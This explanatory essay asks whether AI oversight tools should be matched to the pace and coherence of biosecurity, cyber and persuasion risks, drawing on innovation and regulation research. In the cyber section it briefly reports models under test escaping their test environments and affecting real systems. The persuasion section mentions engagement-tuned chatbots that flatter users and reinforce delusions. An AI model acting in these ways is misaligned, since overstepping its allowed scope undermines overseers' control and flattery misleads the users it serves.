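# Matching AI oversight to how biosecurity, cyber and persuasion risks develop

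## Three AI risks, the tools of oversight, and what pace and coherence mean

General-purpose AI models are computer programs that learn from very large collections of data and can then do many kinds of task, from drafting letters to writing software to explaining a laboratory procedure. AI oversight means steering the people who build and use these models, through laws, standards, company policies and the courts. Much of it concerns three dangers: someone might use AI to help make a biological weapon, AI might carry out cyberattacks or help people do so, and AI might change what people believe or do without their noticing. Biosecurity, cyber and persuasion are each a *risk domain*, a group of AI risks with a common kind of harm.

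The same model is often involved in all three risks, which raises the question of whether one rulebook should cover the model and everything people do with it, or whether each domain needs its own tools. The EU has leaned towards one rulebook. As Chin (2025) points out in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists four risks together: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Whether this approach is sensible depends partly on how similar the domains are.

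### The three domains

The concern in biosecurity is a person or small group that wants to cause mass illness but lacks some of the skill. They would have to choose a pathogen or toxin, obtain materials, produce the agent in a laboratory and release it. AI can explain and troubleshoot parts of this process, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, though equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures may still stand in the way. Specialists disagree about whether AI helps novices more than people who already have training. A large outbreak would be easy to notice, but the steps before it are hard to detect. They are also hard to study because weapons treaties and national security laws limit what researchers may test or publish. Model developers could help stop an attack by filtering requests, firms that make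 synthetic DNA by screening orders, and health agencies by watching for unusual disease. DNA screening and disease surveillance would also work against an attacker who did not use AI.

Cyberattackers are numerous, and criminal groups and state-backed teams already use AI, mostly to speed up what they did before: choose a target, find a weakness in its software, break in, keep access, then steal or destroy something. Harm can also occur without an attacker. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) records cases in which models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic reached beyond their test environments and affected real systems. Ransomware victims usually know they have been attacked, but AI's share in the damage is hard to see, since a rise in recorded attacks may only reflect better detection. Prevention falls to software makers who patch flaws, to the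 organisations under attack, and to AI developers who block suspicious accounts. But blocking accounts does not stop an attacker who runs an *open-weight model* on a private machine, where no provider monitors its use. Anyone can download such a model's trained parameters, and its developer cannot later withdraw it. Defenders need much the same capabilities as attackers, so a rule that blocks vulnerability-hunting outright also hinders the people who patch flaws.

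Persuasion involves the widest range of actors of the three risks. Scammers and propagandists use AI deliberately, while companies that tune a chatbot to keep people talking may unintentionally produce one that flatters users and reinforces their delusions. Persuasion takes few steps: produce a message or a conversation, get it in front of someone, and change what that person thinks or does. Getting it in front of people often costs more than producing it, which is one reason laboratory results may overstate the danger. The harm is also the least visible of the three. In one experiment from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 1,506 people wrote about social media with the help of slanted AI suggestions. Their beliefs moved by 13 percentage points, and fewer than 30% noticed the slant.

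The effect of manipulation may be impossible to measure even when everybody can see the manipulation. Days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake recording surfaced in which a candidate seemed to discuss electoral fraud. The candidate lost, and observers still dispute whether the recording mattered (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025, *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*). It is also unclear who should prevent manipulation. Developers would first have to define it, and platforms control distribution but often not the model. Few governments have a plan, and the *Preliminary Report* of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (2026) cites an OECD assessment of 23 countries in which strategies against disinformation were still the exception.

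### The tools

An *oversight tool* is any means of steering AI developers or users. Most of the tools under discussion for AI have been applied to other industries for decades.

| Tool | What it does | Example outside AI | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Forbids a product or activity | Governments forbid leaded petrol for road cars | Before harm |
| Licence | Makes official permission a condition of starting | A US company needs a licence to run a nuclear reactor | Before harm |
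| Standard | Fixes a technique to use or a result to reach | The US road safety agency sets standards for car parts | Before harm |
| Planning duty | Makes an organisation analyse its own risks, write a plan and follow it | US seafood processors must identify and control the hazards in their own production | Before harm |
| Reporting duty | Makes someone tell the authorities about tests or incidents | Doctors must notify health agencies of measles cases | Usually after one incident, in time for the next |
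| Liability rule | Makes someone pay for harm | The operator of a nuclear plant pays for accident damage even without fault | After harm |
| Voluntary policy | Sets rules that a firm or industry adopts for itself | Chemical companies run a safety programme named Responsible Care | Mostly before harm |

(Scholars of regulation cut the list differently, by whether a rule addresses a firm's planning, its techniques or its results.)

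The last column simplifies how liability works. A liability rule takes effect after harm, but its main purpose is to make companies that expect to pay take care beforehand. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified two situations that weaken this incentive: the party at fault may be unable to pay for all the harm, or may never face a lawsuit. A released pathogen could easily do more damage than any defendant could cover, and a voter nudged by a chatbot will probably never learn that they had grounds to sue. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) makes a similar argument about AI in general, listing harms that go unnoticed or are hard to measure among the reasons to prefer rules that apply before harm occurs. Liability seems better suited to cyberattacks, because victims know their losses and can often put a figure on them. But the attacker is typically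 beyond a court's reach, so the lawsuit would have to target a software maker or an AI developer, and it is hard to prove that AI made the difference.

These tools can be combined. In a later paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) found that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone, because each fails for a different reason. Regulation fails when the regulator knows too little about the risk. This weakness matters a great deal for AI, because someone has to decide in advance what to require if a tool is to apply before harm occurs. That decision is harder when the danger is changing quickly or experts cannot agree on how to measure it.

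### Pace, coherence and maturity

*Pace* is how quickly capabilities, methods and threats in a domain change. It matters to rule-makers relative to how often they revise their rules. Suppose a capability doubles every year and legislators revise the relevant rule every three years. By the next revision, models are eight times as capable on that measure as the ones the drafters had in mind. If legislators revised the rule every year, models would be twice as capable by the next revision. *Rule lag* is the amount of change between the writing of a rule and its next revision.

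In cyber, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which uses evidence from before December 2025, describes AI systems that lose track of long attacks and fail to recover from simple errors. By November 2026, the World Internet Conference could cite models that had carried out multi-step attacks on their own, on practice networks without active defences. A rule written around the earlier weakness would have been outdated within a year. But the three components of pace need not change at the same rate. In biology, models' scores on knowledge tests have climbed fast while the difficulty of obtaining materials may hardly have changed, so capability can grow faster than the threat.

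*Coherence* is how far the people working on a domain share questions, concepts and measures, and keep them over time. A related idea in innovation research is Andrea Bonaccorsi's "search regime", which describes a field by its growth, its convergence or divergence, and the resources it must combine. Persuasion research looks weak in coherence. Researchers disagree about where legitimate influence ends and manipulation begins, and they report effects in units that are hard to compare, such as a change in agreement with a policy in one study and the error rate of people the AI tried to sabotage in another. According to Chin, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has placed weapons, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour within its area of consensus. Persuasion is not on that list, which may be another sign of weak coherence. A coherent field can still be wrong, because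 it can settle on a poor measure and keep using it for years.

*Maturity* is the extent to which a domain has settled measures, known causes of harm, trained staff and working institutions. It includes some of what coherence covers, and adds the people and institutions that act on it. The World Internet Conference grades 24 countries on a similar quality, "governance readiness", and found that fewer than 30% of them had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. Maturity as defined here describes a domain rather than a country, and some parts of a domain can be more mature than others. Computer security, for example, has had emergency response teams and procedures for disclosing flaws for decades, but testing what an AI model can do to a network is a newer practice.

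### Three kinds of fragmentation

People who call AI governance "fragmented" may mean any of three things. Researchers may be divided over questions and measures, which is low coherence. The regulated actors may be numerous and behave differently. Or several agencies or forums may each be responsible for part of the problem. Boulanin and colleagues describe this third kind of fragmentation in diplomacy. The talks behind the UN's Global Digital Compact left out military uses of AI, while the talks on autonomous weapons covered little besides military uses, and neither addressed the weaponisation of civilian AI.

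In biosecurity, researchers are fairly united but the regulated actors are scattered, so the field is coherent in one sense and much less so in another. Evaluators largely measure *uplift*, the improvement in a person's performance of a task that is due to AI help, and compare models with human experts on similar tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all written capability thresholds for this domain into their policies, and each added safeguards to a new model in 2025 as a precaution. But of 375 specialised biological AI tools in a survey that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, only 3% had any safeguards. A second study cited there found high potential for misuse in 23% of the best-performing tools, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. A rule that rests on the agreement among three large companies would therefore miss most of the toolmakers.

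### The claim and its rivals

The matching claim is that oversight tools fitted to a domain's pace and coherence work better than uniform tools. For this claim to have any content, "work better" has to mean something like preventing more harm with the same resources.

In *Regulating Machine Learning*, Coglianese (2023), a scholar of regulation, calls it "surely axiomatic" that regulation must vary when the problems vary. This is close to the claim that oversight should match a risk's pace and coherence. Coglianese argues that regulators need specific expertise. Nuclear regulators do not supervise banks, and no single AI agency could know enough about medicine, cars and stock trading at once. The argument is persuasive, but it does not show that pace and coherence are the traits to match on. It also leaves room for a uniform rule, because Coglianese allows that a rule might instead give firms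 incentives to find and fix their own problems. A planning duty does this, and its wording could be identical for biosecurity, cyber and persuasion. If one such duty worked as well as any alternative in all three domains, the matching claim would be false, however much the resulting plans differed.

The case for matching oversight to pace and coherence could also fail in other ways. The domains might differ little in pace or coherence when measured. In a fast domain, a rule that specifies a technique should become outdated sooner than a planning duty, but it may not. A numerical target should work badly where experts cannot agree on what the number means, but regulators may manage anyway. Researchers also have to measure pace and coherence before they look at which tools succeeded, because otherwise they can redescribe any success as a good fit.

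One rival view favors uniform rules for general-purpose models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act treats these models as a separate class and adds duties for those that carry systemic risk. The technical case for uniform rules is decent. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), groups risks by who has bad intent rather than by domain, because the remedies are shared. Secure model storage, access limits, monitoring and training to refuse harmful requests apply to both would-be hackers and would-be poisoners. Boulanin and colleagues reach a similar view of good practice among developers: "Different diagnostics, same cure". The argument is weakest for persuasion, where often no user intends harm and there is no bad request to refuse.

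Critics of uniform rules answer that the model is the wrong thing to regulate. According to *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025), the features that general-purpose systems share across their uses tend to be technical, such as size and computing power, and don't correspond to any particular danger. Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue that AI has too many functions for one set of prescriptive rules to fit them all. The two camps disagree less in practice, because rules for the most advanced models often supplement sectoral rules, as *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes. Much of the dispute is therefore over what each set of rules should cover.

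The other rival view accepts that oversight should match the risk, but rejects pace and coherence as the traits to match. The obvious alternative is severity. Risk-based regulation, which Fry (2025) surveys and criticises in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, places the heaviest duties on the most serious risks and none on harmless systems. The World Internet Conference prefers to combine urgency with the reach and reversibility of the consequences. Its scheme calls for quick response to frequent, local harms and testing before release for widespread, irreversible ones. It adds that situations *within* one domain can fall into different categories, which makes it harder to match tools to whole domains. Chin uses seven traits, including intent, reach and whether the path to harm is linear. These schemes have scoring problems of their own. For example, Chin rates the reach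 of biological and other mass-casualty weapons as "internalized", meaning mostly confined to those directly involved, even though a contagious disease can spread far beyond them.

Measurability is the hardest alternative explanation to separate from coherence, since experts tend to agree on what they can measure. Comparing biosecurity with persuasion offers some help. Biosecurity researchers largely agree on the question of uplift but can seldom test it directly, because the realistic experiment may be illegal. Persuasion researchers can measure a change of opinion easily and often, but still disagree about whether the change was a harm. If a numerical safety target works in biosecurity and fails in persuasion, coherence probably explains the difference. The reverse result would favour measurability.

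## Innovation research: why fields may need different policies

Many innovation researchers, who study how new knowledge and technologies develop, hold a version of the matching claim. They think a government should find out what state a field is in before trying to speed it up. They focus on grants, laboratories and subsidies rather than bans and licences, so their lessons may not apply to preventing harm. Their work is still relevant because they have tried to measure how fields differ, and pace and coherence are of little use for choosing oversight tools unless somebody can measure them.

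### Search regimes

Computer science, materials science and molecular biology became disciplines only after the Second World War. Bonaccorsi (2008), in *Search Regimes and the Industrial Dynamics of Science*, argued that these new sciences develop differently from older ones such as physics and astronomy. He expected them to grow faster, diverge more and combine new kinds of inputs, and so to differ in all three parts of a *search regime*.

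In convergent search, researchers share a theory and a question. Each result becomes a premise for the next, and together the results support one general conclusion. In divergent search, each result raises several new hypotheses, some of which grow into separate research programmes. The hypotheses may contradict one another, which he calls strong divergence, or merely lie far apart, which he calls weak divergence. Either way, they all fit the general theory, so researchers can't use it to choose between them.

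This kind of divergence can occur in a healthy field. Molecular biologists once believed that each gene corresponded almost exclusively to one enzyme. They later found that the sequence of amino acids does not by itself determine a protein's shape, and that a gene's activity depends partly on where it sits in the genome. They kept the molecular account of life, but needed many more specialised theories to connect genes to diseases. Persuasion research may be in a worse position, because its researchers disagree about what counts as manipulation.

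Bonaccorsi describes a field's inputs in terms of complementarity, the extent to which research needs resources beyond the scientist's own intellect. Complementarity is *cognitive* when people must combine different kinds of expertise, *technical* when they need shared equipment, and *institutional* when organisations with different priorities have to cooperate. Particle physicists need huge dedicated facilities, while nanoscientists use medium-sized microscopes that a regional government could pay for. Medical researchers may need a hospital's data on patients as well as a university's data on genes.

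### Computer science and high-energy physics compared

Bonaccorsi tested whether new sciences behave differently by comparing computer science with high-energy physics, using work published from 1990 to 2001 by the top 1,000 scientists in each. The computer scientists came from a citation ranking and the physicists from a list of the most productive authors. He collected the words in the publications' titles and keywords, and treated a word's first appearance as a sign that a new line of work had begun.

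| Measure | Computer science | High-energy physics |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 9,062 | 41,770 |
| Different words | 18,031 | 50,952 |
| New words as a share of each year's words | 40–60% | 20–25% in most years |
| Share of all word use that goes to the top 250 words | 26.5% | 29.3% |
| Concentration index for the top 250 words | 8.3 | 43.4 |
| Rank correlation of top words, 1991–95 with 1996–2000 | 0.49 | 0.79 |

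The concentration index is the Herfindahl index, the sum of squared shares, which economists use to judge whether a few firms dominate a market. If a field used only four words, with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the index would be 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.52. With equal shares, it would be 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25. Bonaccorsi does not state the scale of his figures, so they can only be compared with each other, and the physics value is about five times the computer science value. Since the top 250 words make up a similar share of the total in both fields, the difference must lie within that group, with a handful of words dominating physics while computer scientists spread their attention more evenly.

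The rank correlation measures persistence. It would be 1 if the most popular words kept the same order from the first half of the decade to the second, and around 0 if the two orders were unrelated. Physicists mostly kept using the same leading words, while computer scientists replaced many of theirs.

The figures on new words are less reliable, because the physics collection is 4.6 times as large as the computer science one. A word counts as new if it has not appeared earlier in the period, and it is less likely to have appeared in a smaller collection. For example, suppose one paper in 2,000 uses a certain word, in both fields, every year. After three years of average output, computer science has about 2,270 papers and physics about 10,440. The chance that no paper has yet used the word is roughly 32% in computer science and 0.5% in physics. The word could therefore easily count as new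 in computer science in the fourth year, even though it was no more common than before.

A larger collection also biases the count in the other direction, because it turns up more very rare words, which look new as well. The net bias depends on how many rare words each field has, and it may be small. Drawing equal random samples of papers from the two fields and counting again would show how large it is. The rank correlation is less affected because it uses only common words, though small counts still change the order near the bottom of a list of 250. The concentration index is probably the least affected. It seems fair to accept that computer science was the less convergent field, but to doubt that its rate of new words was two or three times as high.

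The comparison also covers only two disciplines, which differ in age, size and institutions as well as in subject. Two disciplines are too few to establish a general rule about new sciences.

The evidence on growth is also thin. Bonaccorsi cites estimates that scientific publications overall grew by 1–2% a year, against 8–14% for fields such as human genetics and nanotechnology. But he concedes that outside events can cause a sudden surge, as happened in anthrax research after the 2001 attacks. Publication counts could therefore mislead as a measure of how fast a biological risk is developing, since a jump in papers may reflect new funding rather than a new capability.

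The two fields differed in complementarity. At least one author came from industry in 21.3% of the computer science papers and 13.1% of the physics papers, and IBM ranked just behind three universities among the most frequent affiliations. In physics, 40.7% of papers had an author from a government laboratory or other research centre. A programme that gives universities access to large public facilities would therefore suit physics, but would do little for the links with companies that matter in computer science.

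### Fast growth in three different kinds of field

Fast-growing fields should look alike if speed were the main difference between fields. In *Emerging Search Regimes*, Heimeriks and Leydesdorff (2011) examined three fast-growing fields: biotechnology, genomics and nanotechnology. They defined each field by a group of journals with similar citation patterns and downloaded every article those journals published from 1998 to 2008.

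| Measure (1998 → 2008 where two figures appear) | Genomics | Biotechnology | Nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers in the whole period | 21,833 | 8,617 | 84,044 |
| Growth in papers per year, 1998 to 2008 | 56% | 60% | 131% |
| Authors per paper | 4.7 → 6.0 | 3.6 → 4.6 | 4.4 → 5.1 |
| Papers with authors in several countries | 61% → 74% | 44% → 62% | 57% → 68% |
| Contributing countries | 51 → 64 | 45 → 45 | 75 → 86 |
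| Industry's share of contributions | 3.2% → 3.3% | 4.6% → 5.5% | 6.8% → 3.8% |

Genomics and biotechnology grew at almost the same rate, about 4.5% and 4.8% a year, but the number of contributing countries rose in one field and stayed the same in the other. Companies became more involved in biotechnology and less involved in nanotechnology.

Heimeriks and Leydesdorff measured variety by taking the 500 most common title words in each field, counting them by country, and calculating the *entropy* of the result. The formula is H = −Σ p log p, where p is the share of each item. Entropy is high when the shares are even, so it falls as the concentration index rises. With logarithms to base 2, the four equal words above have an entropy of 2 bits, and the four unequal ones about 1.36.

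They then calculated the mutual information between a paper's country and its topic, which measures how much knowing the country helps to predict the topic. It equals the entropy of the countries plus the entropy of the topics, minus the entropy of the two together. Suppose two countries of equal output work on two topics. If each country works only on a different topic, the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit, and knowing the country is enough to identify the topic. If each country divides its work equally between both topics, the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

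Nanotechnology had the highest variety and the weakest link between country and topic, which suggests that newcomers could find something to work on almost anywhere. In biotechnology the link was strong, so research topics depended much more on local conditions. Some of this contrast may again come from sample size, because biotechnology had about a tenth as many papers. When few papers are spread across many countries and words, chance pairings of the two can look like specialisation.

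The fields' vocabularies also changed in different ways. In 1998 and 1999, more than 30% of genomics papers used the words "gene" and "human" in their titles, but this common vocabulary became much less stable as the field expanded. In biotechnology, shared words such as "cell" and "protein" became more common. Heimeriks and Leydesdorff describe all three fields as divergent, which is hard to reconcile with the biotechnology result. A field can be starting to converge even if it is labelled divergent for the decade as a whole.

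Because of these differences, they argue against "one-size-fits-all" research policy. Governments usually apply the same instruments across several or all fields and expect the same effects, although fields differ in how much researchers need to collaborate, how easily newcomers can enter, and what part companies play. They suggest that some regimes call for international policies and others for regional ones. Judging by their figures, a regional programme would seem to suit biotechnology better than nanotechnology. They oppose governments picking winners just as strongly.

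The argument is plausible but incomplete, because fields can differ in many ways and still respond equally well to the same policy. Testing it would require comparing the results of policies, whereas Heimeriks and Leydesdorff compared publications. Their closest evidence of a policy effect comes from nanotechnology, which became a funding priority in most advanced countries between 2000 and 2003. Before the funding surge, universities, companies and public laboratories tended to work on different topics, but by 2008 much of that division had disappeared. The money may have caused the change, but they had no similar surge in another field to compare it with, and they also mention that companies may have begun to outsource research to universities.

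They also question Bonaccorsi's account, asking what constitutes a regime, how a field moves from one category to another, and what might cause the move. They think comparing whole fields is too coarse, because local research practice, published science and the surrounding society can each change separately. Geneticists, for example, may publish in a stable set of journals while their laboratory tools grow increasingly varied. The unanswered question of how and why fields change regimes is probably the most serious one for AI oversight, because a rule that fits a domain's present regime will stop fitting if the regime changes, and regulators would need some way to notice.

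### What makes a technology "emerging"

AI is often called an emerging technology, a term that researchers used for decades without agreeing on its meaning. In *What Is an Emerging Technology?*, Rotolo, Hicks and Martin (2015) searched 501 social science publications and their references and found 12 studies with a usable definition. From these they drew five attributes: radical novelty, relatively fast growth, coherence that persists over time, prominent impact, and uncertainty and ambiguity. Nine of the 12 studies mentioned impact, but only four mentioned coherence and two mentioned novelty.

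How new a technology is and how fast it grows depend on the domain. Wireless began as laboratory equipment for measuring electromagnetic waves, and it was radically new again when people applied it to telegraphy, then voice, and later data. So a technology's age is a poor guide to whether a domain has had time to adjust to it.

Rotolo and colleagues expect the attributes to change together. At the start, novelty and uncertainty are high, while growth, impact and coherence are low. As the technology takes off, coherence rises because a community forms around it, which may later have its own regular conferences and journals. They based this pattern on general reasoning and earlier work on how technologies spread, not on a measured sample.

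This seems to contradict Bonaccorsi, who expects fast-growing sciences to diverge, but the conflict is partly a difference in vocabulary. For Rotolo and colleagues, coherence means that people have come together and stayed together as a recognisable group, which is close to what "maturity" means here. Such a group can be coherent while its hypotheses multiply, as in computer science. Counting conferences could therefore lead to the opposite conclusion about an AI risk domain's coherence from counting shared keywords.

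Distinguishing uncertainty from ambiguity is also useful. People are uncertain when they know the possible outcomes but not the odds. Ambiguity arises when the list of outcomes is incomplete, or when groups with different values attach different meanings to the technology. More data can reduce uncertainty about how often AI-assisted break-ins will succeed, but data alone will not settle whether a chatbot that changes somebody's vote has informed or manipulated them.

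### Policies that change with a technology's phase

So far the comparison has been between fields. Another school ties policy to how far a single technology has developed. Its subject is the *technological innovation system*: the actors around a technology, the networks that connect them, and the rules they work under. Hekkert, Suurs and colleagues (2007), in *Functions of innovation systems*, argued that studying this structure was not enough, and that analysts should look at the processes that make an innovation succeed. They named seven "functions":

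- entrepreneurial activity
- knowledge development
- knowledge diffusion
- guidance of the search
- market formation
- resource mobilisation
- creation of legitimacy, which includes overcoming resistance

According to Wesche and Hendriks's *The Rise of Technological Innovation Systems in Sustainability Transitions* (2026), analysts use the list by looking for events that strengthen or weaken each function. For example, a new pilot project is a positive sign for entrepreneurial activity, and a cancelled subsidy is a negative sign for resource mobilisation. When analysts find a weak function, they look for the missing or ineffective actor, rule or network that is causing it, and recommend a policy to fix the problem.

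The right policy depends on the phase. Money should go to research and development early on, and later to building a market. Market formation starts with protecting a small niche and moves on to setting demanding targets, such as a required share of electric vehicles by a certain year. Scholars in this tradition describe four "motors", typical patterns in which the functions reinforce one another. They expect a different motor to drive each stage from early science to mass adoption.

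*Functions of innovation systems as a framework to understand sustainable technological change* (Hekkert and Negro, 2009) tests the framework using five studies of renewable energy technologies. Case histories like these can show which functions were active when a technology spread or stalled. They are weaker evidence that matching policy to a technology's phase caused its success, because a government competent enough to match its policies well may do other things well too. The cases also come from one sector, and most work on innovation systems covers European countries.

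### Agreement on problems and agreement on solutions

Wanzenböck, Wesseling and colleagues (2020), in *A framework for mission-oriented innovation policy*, start from the social problem a policy is meant to solve. They classify the problem and the solution separately, each as either divergent (contested, complex and uncertain) or convergent (uncontested, well defined and well understood). This gives four combinations, from a clear problem with an accepted solution to a dispute about both.

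Policy then aims to move people towards agreement on both the problem and the solution. In principle, they can agree on the problem first, adopt a solution before they agree on the problem, or work out the two together. Wanzenböck and colleagues illustrate these pathways with smoking bans, CCTV and wind energy. Because smoking bans exist to prevent harm, this framework is closer to AI oversight than any of the other frameworks.

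In *Mission-Oriented Innovation Policies for the Twin Transition*, Wurm and Wittmann (2023) applied a modified version to German efforts to use digital technology for environmental goals. After 20 expert interviews and two longer interviews, they tentatively concluded that much of the area was in "disorientation", with views divided on both the problems and the solutions. They recommend a "discovery mode" for that situation, consisting of basic research, experiments and monitoring, with only selected efforts to spread particular solutions. They also found that several approaches would have to run at once, because different parts of the area were in different states.

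Persuasion looks like a case of disorientation. In biosecurity, there seems to be more agreement about the problem than about the remedy, although experts still dispute how much AI adds to the danger. But these classifications depend on who makes them. *Making sense of wickedness* (Mueller, Schlaile and colleagues, 2026) argues that subjective perception strongly shapes how difficult a policy problem is, and illustrates this with Dutch innovation policy, where stakeholders viewed the same problems differently. Large AI developers might therefore classify biosecurity differently from the academics who build small biological tools.

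Wurm and Wittmann (2025) argue that researchers have neglected how large problems contain smaller ones. People who cannot agree on a definition of manipulation may still agree that criminals should not clone a relative's voice to ask for money. If so, a regulator could set a firm rule for voice-cloning scams and take a more exploratory approach to political chatbots, and oversight would be better matched to these smaller problems than to persuasion as a whole.

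### From promoting innovation to controlling harm

Most of this research is about how to promote innovation. *Recent advances in TIS research* describes the innovation-system approach as a way to find shortcomings and recommend support for a selected technology. Wesche and Hendriks report the criticism that its users concentrate on developing technologies without necessarily asking whether the innovation has value. A regulator of dangerous AI uses instead wants to reduce them, usually without losing the benefits of the same models.

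Part of the research applies unchanged because some remedies are technologies. Software that screens DNA orders or repairs security flaws needs money, users and legitimacy, like any other product. If screening works but few companies buy it, the weak function is market formation, and a government could strengthen it by requiring publicly funded laboratories to order only from firms that screen.

Complementarity can inform attack prevention as well as research promotion, but the aim is to guard an input the attacker cannot do without rather than to supply a missing one. A biological attack needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so there are several places to stop it. A cyberattacker with an open-weight model and a vulnerable target on the internet needs much less. A propagandist needs an audience, which often means a platform. These differences may be a better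 guide to where a rule should apply than pace or coherence, though Bonaccorsi proposed complementarity for an entirely different purpose.

Reversing the seven functions is less promising. Wesche and Hendriks describe recent work on how technologies decline as supporting rules weaken, money goes elsewhere, and actors leave. A government could try to cause such a decline for a dangerous type of model, but copies of an open-weight model remain usable after its developer has lost interest and funding. Several functions also help both attackers and defenders, as when knowledge about software flaws spreads.

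The greatest difference between promoting a technology and controlling its risks is how much harm a failure can do. A research agency can be pleased with ten projects even if nine fail, but a biosecurity regulator cannot accept one released pathogen because nine other cases went well. So the advice to explore while experts disagree carries different risks in oversight. In innovation policy, waiting for agreement usually delays a useful technology, but in oversight the harm may happen during the wait and may be irreversible. Discovery mode therefore seems reasonable for disputed but recoverable harms, and risky as the only response to a possible epidemic.

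Attackers also behave differently from grant recipients. A scientist who receives a grant generally wants the programme to work, while a criminal studies a rule to get round it, so the rule can change the conditions it was designed for. Attackers also seldom publish what they do, so title words and citations describe the researchers who study a danger. Those researchers can grow quickly in number and disagree loudly while the danger hardly changes, and the reverse can also happen.

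None of these authors measured whether matching policies to a field's state worked better than applying uniform ones. Bonaccorsi says future research should examine how well different policies cope with different regimes. Hillman and colleagues (2009), writing about sustainable technologies, said that little was known even about how different types of governance influence innovation.

Bonaccorsi's evidence on 4,828 nanotechnology patents comes closest to a test. Teams that included both inventors who had published scientific papers and inventors who had not produced higher-quality patents, as measured by a statistical index, than teams with only one kind of inventor. This fits the idea that a field with strong institutional complementarity gains from policies that bring institutions together. But the best teams may simply attract both kinds of inventor, and the evidence includes no comparison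 with a field where such cooperation should matter less. A real test would compare the same policy in fields with different regimes, or different policies in similar fields.

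## Regulation theory: which tool suits which conditions

Scholars of regulation start from a problem that innovation researchers mostly leave aside, which is how a government should intervene when one party's activity can hurt others. Several have tried to work out when each tool succeeds, and most of their answers involve pace and something close to coherence. But the theories give conflicting advice about dangers that change quickly and can do irreversible harm.

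### Rules for planning, action and results

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work they apply to. A firm plans, then acts, and its actions have consequences for other people. A *technology-based rule* applies to the action by prescribing a technique or step, such as fitting a particular filter to a chimney. A *performance-based rule* applies to the consequences, for example by capping the amount of a chemical that workers breathe in and letting the employer decide how to stay under the cap. A *management-based rule*, such as a duty to plan, applies to the planning stage.

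The choice of tool matters because information costs money. If it were free, any of these tools would work. A regulator could, for example, write a perfect technical rule for every factory and rewrite it after every invention. In practice, regulators have to pay for research, monitoring and enforcement, so they need the tool that reaches the goal at the lowest total cost to themselves and to firms. That cost depends largely on how cheaply they can measure results and how alike the regulated firms are. Firms count as alike only if they operate similarly at any one time and their technology stays fairly stable over the years.

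| | Results are cheap to measure | Results are costly to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Firms are alike and their technology is stable | Technology-based or performance-based rule | Technology-based rule |
| Firms differ or their technology keeps changing | Performance-based rule | Management-based rule |

A technical rule suits similar firms because one good technique will work for nearly all of them. A performance rule needs results that are cheap to measure because a regulator cannot enforce a target without checking it. In the bottom right cell, firms differ and results are expensive to measure. Each firm knows much more than the regulator about its own risks and remedies, and a management-based rule is meant to make the firm use that knowledge for the public.

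Regulators can measure a proxy if it tracks the result closely. For example, they can calculate a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns, without measuring them at the chimney. Some AI rules similarly treat the computing power used in training as a proxy for how capable a model will be. But this proxy becomes less reliable whenever developers find another way to make models more capable. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of "reasoning" models, which developers improve through extensive further training after the initial run. It argues that regulators should supervise the companies instead, because fixed thresholds for models soon go out of date.

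The condition of stable technology is about pace, so the framework already contains part of the matching claim, that a technology-based rule should do worse the faster a domain changes. Coherence corresponds less closely to the cost of measurement, because results are costly to assess when they are rare as well as when experts cannot agree on a measure. Everybody knows what a chemical explosion is, but a regulator cannot use explosions to grade a plant that has never had one. Biosecurity regulators would have the same difficulty with epidemics.

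Coglianese and Lazer add that regulators can apply the framework to parts of a problem. Firms that make synthetic DNA, for instance, do fairly similar work, in that they all receive a sequence, make it and ship it. A regulator could prescribe a screening method, or send the firms disguised test orders and count how many dangerous sequences get through. It would have no equally simple way to tell whether a general-purpose model had helped someone towards a weapon. Different parts of biosecurity therefore belong in different cells of the table.

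### The record in food, chemicals and pollution

US meat inspectors used to examine carcasses by sight and smell, which cannot detect bacteria. Laboratory tests can, but perishable meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the results arrive. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture therefore adopted planning rules known as HACCP, for "hazard analysis and critical control points". A processor lists the hazards at every stage of production and picks the points where it can control them. At each point it sets a limit, such as a minimum cooking temperature, and decides in advance how to check that the limit is met and what to do if it isn't.

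Chemical plants came under similar rules after an accident in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984. A 1992 rule from the US workplace safety agency required firms to analyse what could go wrong in each process that used dangerous chemicals, write operating procedures and audit their compliance every three years. By 2003 the rule covered more than 25,000 sites, which were too varied for one technical standard.

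Massachusetts imposes a weaker duty on firms that use large amounts of toxic chemicals. They must plan how to use less, but they need not carry out the plan or publish it. In one survey, about 80% of the plants still reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified.

Coglianese and Lazer found improvement in all three areas, though other causes could explain much of it.

| Area | Change | Reason for doubt |
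|---|---|---|
| Food | Salmonella in meat and poultry fell by about 10–60%, depending on the product; illness from seven bacteria fell by 23% from 1996 to 2001 | There was no comparison group |
| Chemicals | Damage claims fell by 40% from 1987 to 1997 | Half of that period came before the 1992 rule |
| Pollution in Massachusetts | Toxic chemical use fell by 41% from 1990 to 1999, and the state reported an 87% fall in toxic emissions | Many New England states without a comparable programme also beat the national average for emissions |

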